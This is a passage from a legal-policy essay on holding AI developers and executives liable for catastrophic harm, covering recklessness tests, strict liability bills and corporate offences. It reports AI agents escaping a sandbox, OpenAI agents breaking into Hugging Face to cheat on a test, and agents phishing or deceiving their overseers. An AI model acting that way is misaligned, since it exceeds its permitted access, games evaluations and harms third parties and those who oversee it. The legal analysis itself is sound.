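| Knowledge | Awareness that the damage is substantially likely | Awareness, perhaps from an evaluation, that the harm is substantially likely |
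| Unlawful | Breaking an environmental law | Breaking an AI safety law |
| Wanton | Damage clearly greater than the benefits of the project | Harm clearly greater than the benefits of deployment |

The word "unlawful" covers any breach of national law, including one that normally leads only to a civil penalty. A developer who broke California's frontier AI law, for example, could meet this part of the definition, though the prosecution would still have to prove the danger and the defendant's knowledge of it. A state might object to an international court sending someone to prison when its own legislature had chosen a fine. Where there were no relevant safety rules, the prosecution would have to prove that the deployment was wanton.

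#### Disputed probabilities

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the likelihood that a cracked dam will burst, because there are records of other dams but no comparable records of AI catastrophes. Experts disagree widely about the risk. An executive who has said publicly that AI might end in disaster has not admitted that a particular release is substantially likely to cause one.

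The phrase "substantially likely" also suits AI badly because the worst outcomes may be improbable in any single case. McKinnon cites the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. Similarly, if each of a hundred deployments carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, no single one would be substantially likely to cause it, although together they would be very dangerous. The panel's definition covers cumulative acts, which might help if one company made all hundred deployments, but not if twenty companies made five each.

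Drafters could set a lower threshold than "substantially likely" for the most extreme harms, as McKinnon's approach suggests. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone is surely enough to justify criminal punishment if the person taking that risk knows the odds and has no good reason to take it. But a lower threshold would make convictions depend more on whose estimate of the risk the judges believe.

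#### Large claimed benefits

The director of a mine can promise jobs and tax revenue, but an AI executive can promise cures for cancer and an end to poverty, and some of those promises may come true. If a court weighed all the possible benefits of AI against the risk of one deployment, it would find hardly any deployment wanton.

A prosecutor could reply that the court should instead consider what else the defendant could have done. Vanuatu's commentary implies this, because it excludes projects that are responsibly run and do less harm than the available alternatives. The chief executive in the traffic-light example could have kept her model off the internet until the engineers had fixed it, so the benefit to weigh against six deaths was only an earlier product launch. This reading makes the wanton test much more useful against executives who skip a cheap safeguard, but it helps less when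 nobody knows how to make a system safe and the only alternative is not to run it.

The panel's definition also leaves open whether a court should discount the damage by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. A judge might weigh that figure against the lives a new medicine could save, but would find almost any known risk of extinction wanton if the full harm counted. Killean's suggestion of banning certain harms outright would avoid the problem, since no benefit could then justify knowingly taking a substantial risk of extinction.

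#### No visible damage before the event

Environmental destruction usually leaves evidence as it happens, such as cleared forests in satellite photographs or dead fish downstream. The panel's definition of ecocide does not require damage to have occurred, but prosecutors could often show some, which would help them convince a court that worse was likely.

A dangerous AI model may work well until it causes a catastrophe. Before then, the main evidence would be test results and internal messages, most of which belong to the developer. Prosecutors might not learn of the danger unless an employee reported it or a smaller incident exposed it. If they waited for visible harm, they would lose the main advantage of an endangerment offence.

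McKinnon wants the law on postericide to work like the law on drink-driving, which bans a type of dangerous conduct. A definition for AI could include examples, as Killean favours for ecocide. One could be restarting a model that has escaped from a sandbox without first finding out how it got out. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because they have statistics on thousands of crashes, whereas more than eighty governments would have to agree on what is too dangerous in AI with very few incidents to guide them.

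## The view that individuals should not be prosecuted

A person can believe that an AI system might kill millions and still think it wrong to imprison whoever deployed it. Some people think it would be unfair to hold one person responsible for such a disaster, and a few object to punishing anyone for anything. Others think that damages, regulation or convicting companies would do more good. The lawyers who designed the main alternatives have mostly argued that it would be better to start with other measures, not that individuals should be immune.

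### Blame for what an organisation did

When a large organisation causes a disaster, many people have usually each contributed a little. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent's behaviour can depend on its developer, its user and the other agents it works with. Prosecutors may end up charging the person with the most incriminating emails, who may not be the person most responsible.

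That is arguably what happened after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing reached a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Justice Department. The department prosecuted only one individual, Mark Forkner, a pilot accused of misleading the regulator about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Forkner had not designed the software, and his lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. At OpenAI, the easiest people to connect with the Hugging Face attack might be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test run did not need to stop. There would probably be less evidence connecting the executives who set the programme's pace and budget.

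Supporters of personal liability can answer much of this by limiting the offence to decision-makers, which would exclude on-call staff who only give advice. Courts can also divide the blame, as they did in Italy after the ThyssenKrupp fire, when they convicted the chief executive and five other managers and fined the company.

### Fair warning

When a technology is new, it is harder to give people fair warning of what the law forbids. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) quotes an opponent, Kevin Frazier, who thinks that "societal norms around AI are still forming". Frazier was arguing against civil liability under state law, but his point has more force when the penalty is prison. Surgeons can look to what other surgeons do, but someone running a new kind of AI agent has no settled practice to follow. A jury would therefore have to set the standard after the disaster, when missed precautions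 look obvious.

This objection is weaker against an offence of recklessness, because the defendant must have known about the danger. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that requiring a guilty state of mind can make up for some vagueness in a law. If a chief executive has read that her model breaks into systems that control machinery, she does not need an industry standard to know that she should keep it off the internet. The objection is much stronger against punishing gross negligence, or against extending the responsible corporate officer doctrine to AI, because people who never noticed the risk could be convicted under either.

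### Luck

Two companies might run the same test in the same poorly secured sandbox. At one, the agents find no way out, but at the other they reach a hospital's network and three patients die. The two chief executives made the same choice for the same reasons, but only one could face a manslaughter charge. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this moral luck, and one of his examples was a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement and is lucky that nobody is walking there.

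Civil and criminal liability both depend on luck, but insurance can spread the cost of civil liability, while a prison sentence cannot be shared. If a hundred developers take similar risks and one developer's model escapes, the insurer can compensate the victims from the premiums that all hundred paid.

Endangerment offences solve most of this problem, because both chief executives would be guilty of running the test. Luck would still matter somewhat, since prosecutors are more likely to hear about the company whose agents got out. The same is true of drink-driving, and few people think drunk drivers should go unprosecuted because of it.

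### Political prosecutions

Prosecutors may also choose their targets for bad reasons. Baker grants this, predicting that the US Justice Department would use such a case to extract a payoff. Charging an executive personally would be especially effective for this, because she might give up a lot of her company's money to stay out of prison. A government could also prosecute the head of a company that had criticised it and leave a friendlier rival alone.

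Leaving prosecution to the states would not remove the danger, because most state attorneys general are elected. Britain's banking offence partly guards against it by requiring the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions for any case not brought by the financial regulators or a few other public authorities.

The same danger affects most of the alternatives, since a politically motivated official could also fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. In *On the Money* (2026), Baker doubts that AI regulation run by someone like Pete Hegseth or Robert F. Kennedy Jr., both members of Trump's cabinet, would be better than none. Private lawsuits are less exposed to this danger than prosecution or regulation, because a victim can sue without the government's permission.

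### Objections to punishment itself

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso doubt that anyone deserves to be punished, because people's choices come from causes they do not ultimately control, such as their genes and upbringing. They would still let society restrain dangerous people, much as it quarantines people who are not to blame for catching an infection. By that reasoning, a reckless chief executive should lose her power over AI systems, but prison would be hard to justify, since she is dangerous mainly because she runs a company.

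The criminologist John Braithwaite takes a less radical position. In *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), a study of coal mine safety, he argued that inspectors should usually try to persuade managers first and punish them if persuasion fails. An AI regulator could similarly start with advice, then move to warnings, fines, an order to stop and finally prosecution.

Pereboom and Caruso's argument applies to burglars as much as to executives. As long as states imprison people for endangering one stranger, it would be odd to start the reform with people who endanger a city. Braithwaite's approach is compatible with a personal offence because it keeps prosecution in reserve. It also works best when inspectors can make repeated visits, and a catastrophe may happen before they return.

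### Strict civil liability

The best-developed alternative to prosecution would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. The law already applies this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand or rubble from someone's dynamite hits you, you can claim compensation even if the other person took reasonable precautions.

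Weil thinks courts applying ordinary negligence law ask too narrow a question. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

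Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a new safeguard that would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The safeguard would prevent $16 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, if no other developer uses it, a court might decide that leaving it out was reasonable, and the company could save its $10 million and owe the victims nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the accident whether or not its conduct was reasonable, so it would have a reason to buy the safeguard.

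Weil adds that nobody has to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. Companies that think their systems are safe can go ahead, and they pay if they are wrong. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that this is not unfair to developers, because it would only make them pay for the harm and risk they create.

Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something wrongful and no human is at fault. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities with phishing emails. The developer would have to pay the victims if they proved that a human who did the same thing would have committed a civil wrong, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did.

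#### Harm too large to pay for

Damages deter less effectively as the harm grows, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of destruction could lose at most a tenth of that amount, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is only about a tenth as strong as it should be.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models gained dangerous abilities, and would have courts award punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) to cover risks that nobody can insure. An earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), also proposes paying part of those damages into an AI safety fund.

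Courts would award the punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $10 million break-in and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $5 million per test, but the company will probably never pay for the catastrophe directly. A court that wanted to charge the full cost through the break-in would have to add $50 million to the damages, because only one test in ten causes a break-in.

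This is ingenious, but it revives the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the extra sum would be $500 million, and judges have no reliable way to choose between those figures. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation are rarely constitutional, which would probably rule out the larger award.

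Weil accepts that liability can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. He also sees a risk that companies would prevent the smaller disasters without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, a developer might stop its agents from stealing passwords but do nothing about their willingness to deceive the people in charge of them. He would therefore tie the punitive damages to how much the precautions against a small accident would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

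Some who favour civil law prefer negligence to strict liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends it because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. If a model speeds up medical research, the company that built it earns only part of the value, but under strict liability it would owe damages for all the harm. He would make negligence easier to prove by letting a claim go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness whenever a model does something closely resembling a crime. He also concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, partly because they discourage companies from looking for dangers, and he calls for independent experts or regulators to check in advance how developers handle risk.

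### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The group Aguirre runs left out his criminal penalties for executives when it wrote a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable in civil law if their models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
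- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The deaths and injuries could result from one event or add up over twelve months. The bill applies only to general-purpose models that could cause harm on this scale and whose developers have carried out training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be responsible for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm.

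A company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, and victims would not have to show what went wrong inside the model. In a summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

The businesses and people who use a model would be exempt, as would the cloud companies that host it. But Keith Porcaro, another supporter of strict liability, suggests in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that hosts and users might share the cost of damages. He also points out that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data without a new statute.

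The model bill is tougher on individuals than it first appears, because it defines "developer" to include people who control a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over how its models are built or released. Passive investors and board members without that authority are excluded. A chief executive who ran the programme could therefore owe damages personally, even if she had done nothing wrong. Some executives might prefer a criminal trial, because the state would have to prove they were at fault.

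State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties, but only up to $5 million per violation unless critical infrastructure was involved. That is very little for a disaster that killed 100 people, so most of the pressure would have to come from victims' claims.

Legislatures may also limit civil liability. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some claims over mass deaths or injuries. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect only companies that publish safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. If laws like this spread, it will be harder to argue that civil damages make prosecution unnecessary, though this bill would still leave reckless companies open to claims.

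### Convicting the company

#### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe wants the condemnation that comes with a conviction to fall on the company rather than on individuals. His model is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

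In the AI version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only for its own use. They would not need to prove that anybody had a guilty mind. The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

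Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues similarly warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about testing and safety at many AI labs makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. In a case like the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have to explain why it was reasonable to switch off safeguards and restart the tests after two days of repairs. Reversing the burden of proof is much easier to justify for a company than for a person who may go to prison, which is one of the better reasons for a separate company offence.

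Slabe rejects strict criminal liability. He thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and discourage useful work. The offence he proposes has a gap. It covers only companies that both develop and deploy a system, so a water company that carelessly ran someone else's model would not be guilty.

#### Diamantis's proposal to treat AI like an employee

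The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend the American rule that holds companies liable for their employees' crimes, rather than create a new offence. The acts of an AI system that a company controls and benefits from would count as the company's own, and courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

This would immediately make every ordinary offence available, from hacking to fraud. Slabe calls it "an elegant repair" but objects that a company's precautions would make no difference to its guilt. He also thinks the patterns might be difficult and expensive to prove. The requirement of a benefit could also be hard to meet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test whose results OpenAI wanted to be accurate, and a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the company gained nothing.

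#### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, the law would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product. A court could fine the company, make it pay victims, appoint a monitor to supervise it or suspend its activity in the state. The legislature will not consider the proposal until March unless it holds a special session.

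Uthmeier argues that a company whose product helps to plan a crime is "not a bystander". But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that his office did not release the full text of the legislation or specify what a company would have to know or intend. If the law required neither knowledge nor intent, a shop that sold an app could be as guilty as a developer that had ignored warnings about it. Slabe's reasonable-precautions defence would solve much of this problem.

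Uthmeier has not ruled out prosecuting individuals. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him as saying that you "can't lock up a company behind bars". He said his office was examining how much executives knew about the crimes and how involved they were.

### Who bears the cost

The proposals would have different results in the traffic-light example, where a chief executive ignored a warning about her model and six people died.

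| Proposal | The company | The chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's strict liability | Pays the victims, however careful it was | Pays nothing |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Pays only if the failure of the lights counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure | May owe damages too, if she managed the model's development or release |
| Slabe's offence | Guilty if the harm is above the threshold, unless it proves reasonable precautions | Not charged |
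| Diamantis's proposal | Guilty if a court infers a guilty mind and finds a benefit to the company | Not charged |
| Florida's proposal | Faces fines and possibly suspension, if the model's conduct counts as taking part in a crime | Not charged |

Supporters of personal liability object that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. If an early launch would earn an extra $3 billion and carries a 2% chance of a $20 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $400 million and the launch still looks profitable. Supporters of civil liability can reply that the penalty should be larger. That is a fair reply for moderate harms, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

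A harder point to answer is that the person who gains from the risk may bear none of the loss. A chief executive who launches first may receive a large bonus and sell shares at a high price. If disaster follows two years later, the shareholders and insurers pay, and she usually keeps what she has earned. Baker stresses that AI executives are endangering other people "for personal profit". Some executives hold most of their wealth in company shares and would lose a lot of money, but other people could be killed.

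Slabe cites TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea, over failures to guard against money laundering, as evidence that American law can punish a company for poor precautions. The bank paid about $3 billion in penalties, but prosecutors had charged none of its senior executives by the time it pleaded guilty.

Legislators could make executives bear some of the consequences without imprisoning them, by requiring them to repay bonuses or banning them from running AI companies. Britain already disqualifies unfit company directors for up to 15 years. Baker's comparison with drunk drivers also supports a ban, since courts take away drunk drivers' licences as well as jailing them. A ban would remove a reckless person from the job, which is what Pereboom and Caruso's view requires, though a rich executive near retirement might not mind it much.

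A country can also have offences for both companies and individuals. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws. Under these laws, a negligent employer can be fined tens of millions of dollars and its officers can go to prison for up to 25 years.

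## When is deploying a dangerous AI system reckless?

Manslaughter, reckless endangerment and most of the proposed AI crimes depend on whether the decision-maker was reckless. A man who plays Russian roulette with a friend is clearly reckless. Recklessness is harder to judge when the harm is unlikely but would be enormous, because courts have hardly ever tried anyone for taking that kind of risk.

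Suppose a company has built a model that can run computer networks by itself. Its evaluators think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that, within a year of release, the model will escape its users' control and cut off power to a region's homes and hospitals in midwinter, killing 10,000 people. The expected death toll is therefore 10. The chief executive reads the evaluators' report and a written objection from the head of safety, then approves the release. She has taken the same precautions as her main rivals. The disaster happens, and prosecutors charge her over the deaths.

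### The legal tests

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The American Law Institute wanted juries to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew. The code defines criminal negligence similarly, except that the defendant failed to notice a risk they should have noticed.

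According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), a draft for a new criminal code, at least 24 states follow these definitions, though legislatures have often changed the wording. Where the definitions are ambiguous, the commission requires a defendant to know that the risk is substantial, but not to agree that it is unjustifiable. A chief executive who sincerely thinks the release is right for humanity can therefore still be reckless. McKinnon's crime of postericide would be narrower, since it requires awareness that the danger is impermissible.

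The English test has fewer parts. In *R v G & R* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread and caused more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions, holding that a person is reckless about a result if he knows that it might happen and taking the risk is unreasonable "in the circumstances known to him". Under this wording, the risk does not have to be substantial or the conduct grossly worse than normal.

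An earlier ruling had let English courts convict people who had never thought about an obvious risk. The High Court of Australia later noted that Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech in the boys' case, did not accept that requiring foresight would lead courts to acquit people who ought to be convicted.

That decision concerned criminal damage. English prosecutors usually charge gross negligence manslaughter after an unintended death at work. That offence requires a serious and obvious risk of death, but the defendant need not have noticed the risk. California has a similar rule for involuntary manslaughter, so an executive tried in either place could be guilty without having been reckless.

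### The ThyssenKrupp fire

*Dolus eventualis* is harder to prove than recklessness, because the defendant must have accepted the harm as well as foreseen it. Someone who foresees a death but trusts that it will not happen is guilty only of conscious negligence, which carries a much lower sentence. Italian judges argued for years over which of the two applied to Harald Espenhahn, the ThyssenKrupp executive convicted over the fatal fire at the Turin steelworks.

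Espenhahn knew that fire was a danger. A large one had damaged a sister plant in Krefeld, Germany, in 2006, and insurers had pressed the group to install automatic fire suppression. He still put off the spending in Turin. When a fire broke out there, the workers found the extinguishers empty, according to Filodiritto's *The Thyssen accident Court case*. Prosecutors accused Espenhahn of *dolus eventualis* and five other managers of negligence, aggravated because they had foreseen the danger.

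In 2011 a Turin court sentenced Espenhahn to 16 and a half years for voluntary homicide, which DW described as a first in Italy for a workplace accident. The judges reasoned that he had knowingly accepted the risk of a fatal fire to save money. Two years later an appeal court changed the conviction to manslaughter and cut the sentence to ten years. Stol.it's *Gericht in Italien reduziert Strafe für Ex-Thyssen-Manager* reported that the victims' relatives were so angry they refused to leave the courtroom.

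The appeal judges thought that a big fire would have cost the company far more than Espenhahn was saving, so they found it more plausible that he had trusted his staff to put out any fire before it spread. Italy's highest court agreed in 2014, saying that accepting a risk is different from accepting a death. One test is whether the defendant would have gone ahead if he had been certain that people would die, and the court did not think Espenhahn would have.

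German courts have sometimes been less lenient. In 2016 two men raced their cars through central Berlin at up to 170 km/h, ran several red lights and killed another driver. Germany's highest criminal court upheld a murder conviction for the driver who hit the victim's car. The defence had argued that the men must have trusted that nothing would happen, since a crash could have killed them too, but the court accepted that this driver had felt safe inside his own car.

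The chief executive who approved the release would have a better argument than the Berlin driver. She would surely have stopped the release if she had known that 10,000 people would die, if only because it would ruin her company. Under the reasoning in the ThyssenKrupp case, she lacked *dolus eventualis* because she trusted that the disaster would not happen. An American prosecutor would not have to contest this point, because recklessness under the Model Penal Code covers people who know about the risk, whether they hope the harm will not happen or do not care.

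A defendant can still go to prison if prosecutors fail to prove *dolus eventualis*. Espenhahn's final sentence in Italy was still almost ten years. He and a colleague, Gerald Priegnitz, returned to Germany, where a court in Essen ruled in 2019 that the Italian warrant was valid. They appealed to a higher court in Hamm, ANSA (2019) reported. They lost and received five years each, the most German law allows for negligent killing.

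### Whether 1 in 1,000 is a substantial risk

The best authority for a prosecutor is *People v. Hall* (2000), a Colorado Supreme Court case about a skiing death. Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, was skiing too fast to stop at Vail in 1997 when he flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb, who died of his head injuries. Two lower courts threw out the manslaughter charge, and one of them reasoned that a risk of death was substantial only if death was more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and sent Hall for trial.

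The Colorado Supreme Court held in People v. Hall that courts must weigh both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Someone who points a revolver with one bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, though the chance of death is at most one in six. The chance that Hall would kill somebody on that ski run must have been well below that. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain.

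The court also said that judges should not describe conduct so generally that they leave out what made it dangerous. Installing a heater is normally safe, but a Connecticut court had found a substantial risk of death when somebody wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. By the same reasoning, the question is how dangerous it was to release this particular model after the evaluators' warning. It would not help the chief executive to show that companies release models every month with almost no deaths.

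Other authorities also suggest that a low probability of harm can be enough for recklessness. In *Minor v. State*, another Russian roulette case, a Maryland court treated a risk as substantial even if harm was improbable. The Model Penal Code's commentary says that "less substantial risks might suffice" if the defendant has no pretence of a justification. *5.4 Recklessness*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the country's criminal code, cites a textbook that counts any risk above a "bare logical possibility" as substantial if the conduct has no social value.

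On average, one turn at Russian roulette causes a sixth of a death, while the release causes 10, or sixty times as many. If courts multiplied the probability of death by the number of deaths, they would judge the release far worse.

#### Arguments against

No court has multiplied the probability of harm by the number of possible deaths in this way. When the Colorado judges discussed the magnitude of the harm, they were comparing death with minor injuries, and they did not say that 10,000 possible deaths could make up for a chance as low as 1 in 1,000. Australian courts have described the necessary risk as "real and not remote" and have refused to treat it as a matter of percentages, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness*. California's standard jury instruction on criminal negligence requires a "high risk of death or great bodily injury", and a defence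 lawyer would argue that 0.1% is not high.

People also accept a chance of this size in ordinary life. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one for every 6,000 licensed drivers, so six years of ordinary driving involve about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death.

A test based only on expected deaths also has problems. Ten workers died building the Channel Tunnel between England and France. Anyone who plans a project of that size can predict that some workers will probably be killed, but nobody thinks starting it is a crime. Unlike the residents of a blacked-out region, the tunnel workers knew their jobs were dangerous and were paid to do them. The test would not account for this difference.

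The 1 in 1,000 figure is only the evaluators' judgement about something that has never happened. In *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, Johnson notes that many theorists doubt whether such a harm has an objective probability, while courts routinely talk as if it does. He sides with the courts and finds an answer in the Model Penal Code, based on what the defendant knows. Australian law similarly relies on how a reasonable observer would have seen the risk at the time. A court would need to find only that 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate to act on, not that it was correct.

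#### One requirement or two

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the Code's "substantial" and "unjustifiable" requirements are independent or affect each other, a question Simons (2022) raises in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* If they are independent, a small enough probability of harm rules out recklessness, however bad the defendant's reasons were. If they affect each other, a small probability can be enough when the reasons are poor.

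The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would drop the separate threshold. Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined* that, in their view, people are reckless if their reasons clearly don't justify the risks they believe they are imposing. Someone with weak reasons would be reckless to impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, or even a much smaller chance.

Treating the requirements as connected seems better for catastrophic risks. A fixed minimum probability would excuse people who risk the lives of everyone in a region for no good reason, as long as the chance of disaster was low enough. Tunnel builders would not need that minimum to protect them, because they can show that their project is worthwhile and that they took proper care. In states whose courts follow *Hall*, a judge would probably let a jury decide whether the release posed a substantial risk.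 The outcome is less certain in California.

### The benefits of the release

Surgery is the usual example of a justified risk. A surgeon is not reckless to perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. In a passage quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the Model Penal Code's chief drafter likewise says that people may create even substantial risks for a proper purpose.

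An AI company would say that its model also saves lives. Suppose hospitals would use it to diagnose cancer earlier, saving 400 people in its first year. A three-month delay would then lead to about 100 more deaths, ten times the expected number of deaths from the disaster. If those figures were reliable and there was no safer way to get the benefit, it would be hard to call the release unjustifiable.

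A prosecutor could attack both conditions. The company might have been able to save most of the cancer patients at much less risk by giving the model to hospitals first, without letting it run other people's networks. Claims about lives saved are also often as speculative as claims about disasters. The chief executive could not consistently dismiss the evaluators' estimate as guesswork while relying on her marketing department's estimate of lives saved.

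Her reasons at the time would matter too. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission would have juries consider how far the conduct was intended to serve legitimate social interests, and how likely it was to succeed. If the company's records mentioned only a competitor's launch date, a jury might give little weight to benefits for cancer patients that were first mentioned at trial. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because the patient agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas many of the people who would die in a blackout would never have used the model.

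Courts have little experience with arguments that a risk was justified. The Attorney-General's Department found no reported Australian case in which a defendant had defeated a charge of recklessness with this argument. It thinks prosecutors rarely charge people who had a good reason for taking the risk, and that defences such as duress cover most of the remaining cases.

### A rival would have released it anyway

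The chief executive might also say that her release did not add to the danger, because a less careful company would have released a similar model if she had waited.

Criminal law generally does not excuse people because someone else would have caused the same harm. A drug dealer is guilty even if the customer would have gone to another dealer, and a killer is guilty even if a second gunman was waiting round the corner. If every AI company could use the others' recklessness as a defence, none of them would be guilty.

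The argument is more defensible as a claim about choosing the lesser evil. Suppose the rival's model had a 1 in 500 chance of causing the same disaster, or 20 expected deaths. If the chief executive's release persuaded the rival to give up, the expected deaths would fall from 20 to 10. If the rival went ahead anyway, they would rise to 30. Her release would therefore save lives on average only if it had more than a 50% chance of stopping the rival's, and it could easily make the rival hurry instead.

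Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code allows a defence for people who choose the lesser evil. They cannot use it against a charge that requires only recklessness if they were reckless in bringing about the dangerous situation or in judging that they had to act. A company that had spent years racing its rivals might therefore have trouble claiming that the race had left it no choice.

The defence could sometimes deserve to succeed. If a rival was about to release a model that attacked power stations, and the chief executive released hers early so that the stations could use it to protect themselves, she would have a good reason for taking some risk. But she would need evidence about that particular rival, because a general belief that somebody else will always be less careful would justify almost any release.

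### What the industry standard is

The Model Penal Code compares defendants with a "law-abiding person", not with the average competitor, so a whole industry can in principle fall below the standard. The classic authority is a civil case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but the appeals court found these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

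It is harder to persuade a criminal jury that normal practice is a gross deviation. When Indiana prosecuted Ford over the Pinto, the company's lawyers argued that the car was about as safe as other small cars of its time, and the jury acquitted. Jurors may have similar doubts about jailing an AI executive for a risk that all her competitors were taking. Evidence of what careful companies do would therefore be very important, and some now exists.

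The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add before releasing a model that has them. At the end of September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, according to *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, complains that the frameworks and the accord are voluntary. He wants personal consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous or who ignore their safety teams' warnings.

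Voluntary promises can still be evidence. If the chief executive had promised independent audits in September and released the model in November without one, a prosecutor could say that she had fallen below a standard she had accepted. Awkwardly, this argument would not work against a company that had promised nothing. The accord reduces that problem a little because it gives several companies the same commitments, which an expert witness could describe as normal practice.

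On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A prosecutor could use these decisions to show that a leading company can wait, which would weaken the excuse that competition makes delay impossible.

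But one cautious company does not set the standard for everyone. A defendant has to fall far below reasonable conduct, not just somewhat below the best in the industry. Anthropic's decision was also only a few days old at the start of December, so other companies had not had time to follow or reject it.

These sources cover procedure better than they cover how much risk is too much. An expert could testify that responsible companies test their models, commission audits and report to their boards, but would find it much harder to show that these companies refuse to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster. A chief executive who followed all the usual procedures and then made a terrible decision would therefore be fairly well protected from criminal liability.

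### The release decision under each test

On the current facts, the chief executive knew about the risk, could point to some benefits and was about as careful as her rivals.

| Test | The prosecutor's main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
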